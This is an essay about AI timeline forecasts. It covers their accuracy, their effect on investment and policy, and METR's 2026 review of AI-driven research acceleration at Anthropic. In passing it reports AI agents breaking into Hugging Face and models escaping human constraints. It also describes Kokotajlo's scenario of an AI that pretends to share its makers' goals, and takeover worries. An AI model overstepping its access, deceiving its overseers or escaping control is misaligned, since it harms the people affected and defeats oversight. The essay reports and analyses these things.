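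Todd himself underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though he had given it only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but even it underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

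Forecasters didn't always underestimate progress. Epoch AI found that they had overestimated it on some benchmarks in 2025, and most of them were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd also has an interest in the result, because readers had accused him of hype. But his figures are easy to check, and they seriously weaken the claim that people who expected fast progress were repeating advertising. Gyges had written that almost every important detail of *AI 2027* was wrong.

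Good scores haven't made such forecasters sound more believable to everyone. Wennerberg (2026) attributes this to their manner in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, written after the group's next update that November. Wennerberg accepts that the forecasters are sincere, but says that most people who expected a sizable chance of extinction within a year would be beside themselves, and wouldn't be making "pretty charts about it". The careful wording that protects a forecaster's reputation with other forecasters may make everyone else trust them less.

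The scores also cover only the opening of the scenario, since nobody can yet grade the takeoff or either ending. *AI 2027* did worse on politics than on technology. Its authors considered public concern about AI their biggest miss, as it had barely moved on the survey they had chosen to track it. In the scenario, China's leaders merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and commit their resources to catching up. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that this didn't seem to have happened, although Chinese models were only about four months behind, close to what they had predicted. An American official who refuses to pause because China won't is relying on the predicted Chinese push to catch up, which had so far not come true.

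## 2023–2026: whether forecasts moved investors and governments

Advocates of discretion feared that public forecasts would contribute to an AI race, while advocates of openness hoped they would help governments prepare. By late 2026, there were about three years of data on spending, share prices and laws to check whether either had happened.

Some people worry that investors will pay attention to forecasts that AGI is near, ignore the warnings about its dangers, and put money into AI companies, which will spend it on chips and researchers and reach AGI sooner.

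Some forecasters doubt that forecasts move investors much. One worried about this before publishing a paper on timelines, but noticed no jump afterwards in the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Venture capitalists who took an interest mostly seemed to want startups that build products on existing models, since few of their firms are large enough to invest in a leading AI developer. In this forecaster's experience, people who took short timelines seriously nearly always came to worry about the risks too. But the forecaster admitted that people who write to a forecaster aren't typical investors.

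### Spending on data centers

Much of the money for AI computing comes from a few technology companies that build enormous data centers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* adds up their capital spending for each year (the 2026 figure is partly an estimate):

| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
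| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

Spending fell slightly in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Those warnings could still have raised spending later, because companies plan data centers well ahead. The more famous forecasts came out when spending was already climbing steeply. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* measured the spending of five companies from their financial filings and found growth of about 70 percent a year since March 2023. If the trend continued, they would spend $770 billion in 2026. The two sources count slightly different things, but spending in 2026 roughly matched a trend that began before *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. An essay that doubled spending would probably show up in figures like these, but one that added a few percent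 would not.

Paying customers gave the companies an ordinary reason to spend. Synergy Research Group estimated in *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) that generative AI was already adding $50 billion a quarter to the revenue of the large data-center operators. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent. Microsoft's finance chief said the company still had more demand than it could meet.

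Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence in the same quarter's results. Amazon and Google, which account for nearly three-fifths of the four biggest companies' planned 2026 spending, never mentioned it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the expense by predicting that the company's cloud business could grow more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. A word count is a crude test, since an executive can believe in AGI and still talk to shareholders about cloud revenue, but it suggests that these two companies didn't need to invoke AGI to justify their spending.

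Meta cited forecasts of superintelligence when explaining its spending to investors. On its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more years. He said Meta should therefore build capacity early to be "prepared for the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence came later, Meta would use the computers for its existing business, and in the worst case it would stop building for a while until it needed more capacity. Meta planned to spend $70–72 billion in 2025, and a year later its plan for 2026 was $135–145 billion.

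This is the clearest documented case of a company considering timelines in a large investment decision. It also shows that a company can justify building early without being confident that superintelligence will come soon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building early wastes $20 billion if superintelligence comes late, and that failing to build costs $180 billion if it comes soon. Building early is then worthwhile if the probability that it comes soon is above 10 percent, because 0.1 × 180 = 0.9 × 20. A forecast changes the decision only if it moves the chief executive's estimate across that threshold, so a move from 5 to 15 percent matters and a move from 30 to 50 percent doesn't. Zuckerberg thought the waste would be small, which implies a low threshold, and Meta may have passed it long before most of the public forecasts came out.

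Zuckerberg didn't say whose timelines he meant. He could have got them from his own researchers, many of whom he had just hired from competitors. On the same call he said he wanted Meta to become the leading AI lab and that its advertising business could profitably use far more computing power, so competition and revenue were also among his reasons for spending. He was also speaking to investors whose money he was spending, which gave him a reason to make the spending sound farsighted.

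Three months earlier, Meta's shares had risen as much as 11 percent on the evening Zuckerberg said superintelligence was coming "sooner rather than later". But Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) attributes the rise to the profits Meta announced at the same time, which were well above expectations.

By late 2026 shareholders were often unhappy about the spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in one day after its October results, partly because its search business had slowed. Amazon fell about 7 percent. Executives could ignore this while they were paying for data centers out of profits, but Fitzgerald calculates that the four biggest companies' free cash flow, the money left over after such investments, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. With less cash of their own, the companies depend more on what lenders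 and shareholders believe. Persuading investors that AGI is near may therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in 2024.

### How much sooner the extra money would bring AGI

Even if publicity did bring in extra money, the date might not move far. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Assume that total capacity grows at the same rate, and that forecasts cause a one-off addition of 10 percent. Capacity then reaches any threshold earlier by the time *t* that ordinary growth would have needed to add the same 10 percent:

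2.5^*t* = 1.1, so *t* = ln(1.1)/ln(2.5) = 0.095/0.916 ≈ 0.10 years, or about five weeks.

A tenth of the 2026 spending would be around $78 billion, and it seems unlikely that an essay prompted that much. Aschenbrenner's fund never reached that size. A fund that buys shares from other investors also doesn't directly pay for data centers, though it may raise the price at which companies can sell new shares.

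The answer changes if publicity raises the growth rate of capacity and not just its level. Suppose AGI needs 100 times today's capacity. That takes 5.0 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and 4.6 years at 2.75-fold, so AGI would arrive almost six months earlier. The answer also changes if the field is small. If Thiel's backing doubled the computing power available to AGI researchers in 2010 (nobody has measured this), then at 2.5-fold annual growth it would have brought AGI forward by ln(2)/ln(2.5) years, or about nine months. People who regret the 2010 introductions may therefore have a better case than those who regret the 2024 essays.

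The estimate of five weeks could be too high, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Until they are built, extra money may mostly raise chip prices without producing many more chips.

The estimate could also be too low. Epoch AI thinks that the top developers use a minority of the world's AI computing power, and that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world total has grown. Money given directly to a leading developer may therefore move the date by more than the same money spread across the industry. The calculation also leaves out talent, and a brilliant researcher who switches to AI after reading a forecast might find an algorithm worth more than 10 percent.

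It also doesn't cover safety, which is what most worried people care about. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an investor who funds one more serious competitor usually raises the risk of disaster, even if AGI doesn't arrive any sooner.

### Bond yields around model releases

Spending totals reflect everything that happened in a year, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of a forecast. Economists often deal with this problem by comparing prices just before and after a piece of news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to AI. The version revised in July 2026 examines US government bond yields around the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

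The study used government bonds because they have no direct connection to AI. Investors have less reason to save for the future if they expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. In both cases they should want fewer long-term bonds, so bond prices should fall and yields, the return a buyer gets at the current price, should rise.

Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks after a release. To check that this wasn't luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets of dates, each with as many dates per year as there were releases, and measured how often yields moved as much around those dates.

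They also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for AGI moved earlier or later on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell around the 17 releases. If yields were unrelated to release dates, a fall that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 4 percent of the time over 30 days. A stricter test, which shifts the whole series of yields back and forth in time, gave 3 percent and 12 percent. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases.

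Bond investors may respond to news that AGI is closer, but in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, the theory implies that each model release either made investors expect annual consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points more slowly, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to see why a better model would make either extreme less likely.

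Andrews and Farboodi mention several other explanations. For example, AI might shift wealth toward people who save most of their income and put it in bonds, or faster growth might make the government better able to pay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully took this into account.

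*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) weakens the result considerably. Björkegren looked at 47 releases, 23 of them "open" models that anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the closed models and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. The two papers used different sets of models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the link to AGI dates appears in only one of them. Björkegren also pointed out that in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, the releases of 2023 and 2024 added up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points, which is suspiciously large for yields that averaged around 4.25 percent.

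The findings on shares matter more to the argument about publicity than those on bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mostly moved no differently around model releases than around random dates. If a new OpenAI model doesn't reliably raise Nvidia's share price, a forecast of one probably doesn't either. However, investors may have expected the releases and bought shares beforehand, and an essay is harder to anticipate.

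Nobody seems to have done this kind of study for forecasts. It would need several dozen influential ones published on dates unrelated to other news, and there haven't been that many.

### The essays of February 2026

Two essays came close to a natural test. Early that month Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on the social network X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people hadn't yet grasped that a pandemic was coming, and said AI had crossed a threshold. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*

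 reports 20 million views within a day and 65 million within two, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a total of more than 80 million.

Software companies lost a huge amount of value that month, but the losses began before Shumer's essay had spread widely. Edwards (2026) described them in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull* early on February 10, when the essay was only starting to spread. In a February 15 newsletter, the technology analyst Benedict Evans also placed the crash in the week before the essay, which he advised people to read for its psychology, not to agree with it (Evans, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributed the selling to fear that language models would replace software companies' products. Investors seem to have been reacting to the models, as Shumer was.

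There is better evidence that the other essay moved investors. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", with Alap Shah as co-author. It is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is at 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reports that IBM fell 13 percent and that three software firms, Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, each fell more than 9 percent. Citrini had named many of the companies whose shares fell.

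DePorre (2026), a market commentator, called the memo the primary reason for the selling that same afternoon. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the dip may have been the first that a self-published work of fiction helped cause. Another commentary on TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's tariffs, though its author thought fear of AI did more of the damage. IBM also faced a separate problem that day, when Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that many IBM mainframes still run.

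One could partly separate these causes by comparing the companies that Citrini named with similar ones it didn't, since tariffs should have hurt both groups. *AI Agents in Financial Markets (2026)* studied how news about AI agents affected share prices that month, but it didn't report February 23 separately because it overlapped with another event the next day.

The memo probably still contributed to what happened in the market that Monday, because so many people who were trading at the time said they were reacting to it.

 

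Alarmed investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace, which is more telling than how much of their alarm came from Citrini's memo. Some of that money may have gone into chips and data centers, but nobody has traced it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, a kind of public criticism that a private memo would have escaped.

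### The case for telling governments

Helen Toner's argument for telling governments doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2027. She points out that when short timelines still meant 10 or 20 years, people with long timelines could reasonably disagree, saying there was no sign of advanced AI in the next 30 years and preparing would be a waste of time. Now many of the skeptics expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, as the alarmists once did, and preparing could take as long as ever.

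The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations to follow later. A government that needs three years to pass a law and several more to apply it has little slack even if AGI is 15 years away.

One reader of Toner objected that long timelines have shortened only among the technology people she knows. Surveys suggest the change is wider, at least among AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median estimate for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the estimate for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. An estimate that can move that far in a year isn't much of a guide to the date, but it is a decent reason to plan for an early one.

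If Toner is right, officials can learn most of what they need from a mild forecast. "Probably within 20 years, possibly within five" is enough to justify better security at AI companies and more safety research, and it is less likely than "2027" to frighten anyone into a crash program. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments should ask how to prepare for a range of futures, with policies they can change as events unfold, instead of asking for a specific year. But officials can easily put off acting on a mild forecast, because they have many problems to deal with sooner.

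### Experiments that varied the date

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether an earlier date makes people more willing to act. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and the fourth was a control. Everyone then answered questions about their worries and about three policies: a universal basic income, limits on automation, and money for retraining workers.

 

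Support for these three policies generally didn't rise as the date came closer, and neither did concern about losing jobs. People who read any of the forecasts were more concerned than the control group, but no more in favor of the policies. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, though probably not one of fifteen.

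The result counts against the hope among advocates of openness that a near date will make the public demand precautions. It also doesn't support the fear that a near date will cause panic. But the experiment was about jobs, and it doesn't show how people would respond to a warning about extinction or about China. It also tested ordinary adults, who don't decide whether to start a government AGI project.

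The evidence on officials is weaker. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Comparing the two waves can show the combined effect of ChatGPT and everything else that happened that year, including the open letters. It can't isolate the effect of a forecast, because nobody randomly assigned officials to hear one.

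### What governments were responding to

The other way to look for an effect is to check the reasons governments gave for their actions. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like program, which is still the clearest case of an official body acting on the idea that AGI is near. Vice President Vance's remarks in 2025 are the clearest case of a senior official having read a forecast. Neither the recommendation nor the remarks led to a law.

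In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, to study how the technology is likely to develop. Congress was requesting forecasts, but it didn't endorse any particular date for AGI.

State laws have relied even less on predicted dates. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers models above a certain amount of training computation, whenever they appear. Its stated background is a report by experts Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill, not a prediction of AGI. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that California was suing OpenAI over an incident that had already happened, a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

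Released models prompted the most forceful federal action. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. An official can support this kind of testing without a view on when AGI will arrive, because it measures what a model can already do. Forecasts may still have influenced people in the White House, but outsiders can't check, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in November.

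In the midterm elections that month, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about AI in connection with lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely and that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well. Forecasters may have had some influence through those groups, since people who expect AGI soon have a reason to fund them. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so it has no record yet.

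People who favor discretion expected the worst reaction to come from China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The essay cited signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints, which suggests that the behavior of existing models influenced it more than any predicted date. The same month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards. A journal essay doesn't reveal what Chinese leaders have decided in private, but this one did warn its readers that AI was dangerous, whereas Campos had feared that governments would hear only that it was powerful.

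## 2026: public forecasts based on evidence the companies withhold

By 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo had come to think that secrecy about AGI was more dangerous than publicity. His post *Training AGI in Secret*, for the AI Futures Project, guesses that AI companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected the gap to grow once a company had AGI. Its leaders would be using the system to automate research, and they would fear that announcing it would lead to a public backlash, faster competitors and perhaps a government shutdown. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money.

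A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and some White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. An engineer might suspect that the AI was only pretending to have the goals its makers wanted, but it would have behaved well so far, and redesigning it so that people could follow its thoughts would take a lot of time and make it less capable. Kokotajlo thought such a group would most likely conclude that a dangerous system was safe. He didn't expect the president to be much of a check. If the company had briefed the president early and asked for help against Chinese spies, the president would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

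Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view, that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He had also thought that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now thought that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about the milestones anyway, just as Stalin had known more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

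Kokotajlo still didn't want companies to publish their models' weights. He proposed that once a company's AI reached a certain level, the company should post its best internal scores on a public leaderboard, let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under close monitoring, publish its argument that the models are safe, and let employees criticize that argument online without asking permission. He was less confident in these measures than in the case for openness.

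One reader objected that China isn't the only rival. American AI companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure would tell them things they don't already know. It could point them toward the right research, help them raise money and let them train their own models on the leader's answers. Another reader replied that this matters for safety only if companies with closer competitors spend less on precautions. In that reader's view, investors and people in the industry mostly already know what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because no credible source has confirmed it.

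Kokotajlo's argument for changing his mind addresses the fear of alarming rivals better than the fear of helping them. A company that is already working as hard as it can will still go faster if it learns which of its research projects to drop. His argument is therefore strong for publishing test scores and safety arguments, which reveal little about method, but weaker for publishing a detailed account of how a company does its research. In 2026 Anthropic had to decide how much of such an account to release.

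### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of judging such things about one's own work.

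That summer Anthropic invited METR to look at the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR had no access to the unreleased models and didn't ask to try them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

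METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program so that it passes a set of tests. It may not extend to work that is much harder to grade, such as choosing a research project that will look worthwhile in two years.

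The main public evidence comes from an index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
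| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

A pace of 1.9 times means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. But the 95 percent interval allows only for errors in the models' scores. The wider range comes from changing the assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The public figures alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

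In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, explains that someone who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump in ability, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and no other change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend. Nobody outside the company could have plotted the data for those models, and publishing it gave readers some of what Kokotajlo had wanted from a leaderboard.

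### What AI contributed

METR was confident that Anthropic's faster progress didn't come from faster growth in the computing power it used for training. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees didn't agree on the cause either. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its criticism of the survey in May.

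A 12-fold speed-up for researchers sounds impossible to square with a mere doubling for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast transformative AI in 2020, now works at METR, but she didn't work on this assessment or see the unredacted version. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. AI models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute grows at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because she isn't sure how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.
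2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each. Researchers then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to find improvements 2 to 3 times as fast with the usual supply of computing power.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. By now the necessary speed-up might be around 10 times.

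Cotra found it striking that the result is close to what the staff reported. The match is only weak confirmation, though, because the result depends heavily on the second step. If experiments are scarcer than ideas, even a 10-fold speed-up in researchers' work would have a much smaller effect.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to have METR remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It could also tell readers whether Anthropic had used this right, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without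 revealing what they concealed.

According to Cotra, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, though readers do have its conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Forecasters want to know whether that is right, but they can't examine the argument for it.

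Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a competitor could use a good account of what is holding back Anthropic's research to learn which problems to solve first and which ones Anthropic had already solved. But the company would have wanted to keep such an account from its competitors even if faster AI progress posed no danger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave both reasons, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

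Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had seen a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, since METR found the unpublished evidence the most informative. But that evidence probably didn't settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, also asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, repeating that the material could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing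 the material but saying this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what other AI developers might learn, and a parliamentary committee doesn't develop AI. If the company is worried that politicians would leak the report, which is a real risk, the discussion should be about how to prevent leaks. Officials at the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could read the report and advise the committee. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would take the decision away from the company.

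### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In a risk report published in August, before METR finished its work, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version. Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

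Anthropic privately recognized that its estimate could be too high or too low, and it could easily have fallen on either side of 2. The public sentence that the company hadn't reached 2 wasn't false, but it left out the possibility that it had. The number matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

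In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that, from her reading of METR's findings, Anthropic had now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

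Without METR, nobody outside the company would have known that the private wording was less certain than the public wording. Anthropic allowed METR to reveal this, which counts in the company's favor. Still, the public had only the more reassuring version for about three months. If AI keeps shortening the time between models, a three-month delay will span a larger share of AI development.

### Forecasts after the report

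Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project revised its dates. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all considered it likely that SAR would arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. They said METR's assessment had influenced them more than any other single source, though many other things had too.

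They first estimated how much of the speed-up to credit to AI, arriving at 1.7 times the historical pace. Treating the contributions as factors that multiply gives a similar number, since 80 percent of a doubling is then 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The result depends a lot on the overall speed-up. With the same 80 percent share, it would be about 1.2 if Anthropic's overall pace had risen 1.3-fold and 2.4 if it had tripled.

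By this measure, real progress was five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*, which the group had been describing as too fast earlier in the year. The group then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
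| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but several of them use data that Anthropic collected about itself. If its staff overrate what AI does for them, or its benchmark scores exaggerate the change, more than one forecast in the table will be too early.

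The last row needs the most care. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. When a reported result had such low odds, the usual explanations are that something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or the measurement was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked at length for errors in their model but said they hadn't reached strong conclusions. Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure assumes the measurement was right. When they also required the runs to show a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

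An outsider's forecast therefore depends on how much they trust METR. Suppose you would give SAR in 2027 a 65 percent chance if METR's central estimate is right and 25 percent if it is badly off (the numbers are invented). If you are 90 percent confident in METR, your overall forecast is 61 percent. If you are 50 percent confident, it is 45 percent. Hearing something about METR could move you from one forecast to the other without changing your mind about AI.

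Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors. They also called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A forecast that relies heavily on redacted evidence is already part of the case for a policy that would cost AI companies a great deal. This is uncomfortable even for the policy's supporters, because opponents can fairly say that nobody has shown them the evidence.

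In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz lists several other people who changed their forecasts, including Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who thought AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 at not far below 50 percent and complained that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing about their own progress, so it should not have taken a few people from METR to convince anyone.

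One good answer is that AI companies would have reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Jessica Taylor made that argument in 2019 and proposed a trusted arbiter, a role METR had now roughly filled. Many forecasters evidently, and rightly, found METR's judgment much more informative than the companies' own statements.

### Automating AI research is not the same as superintelligence

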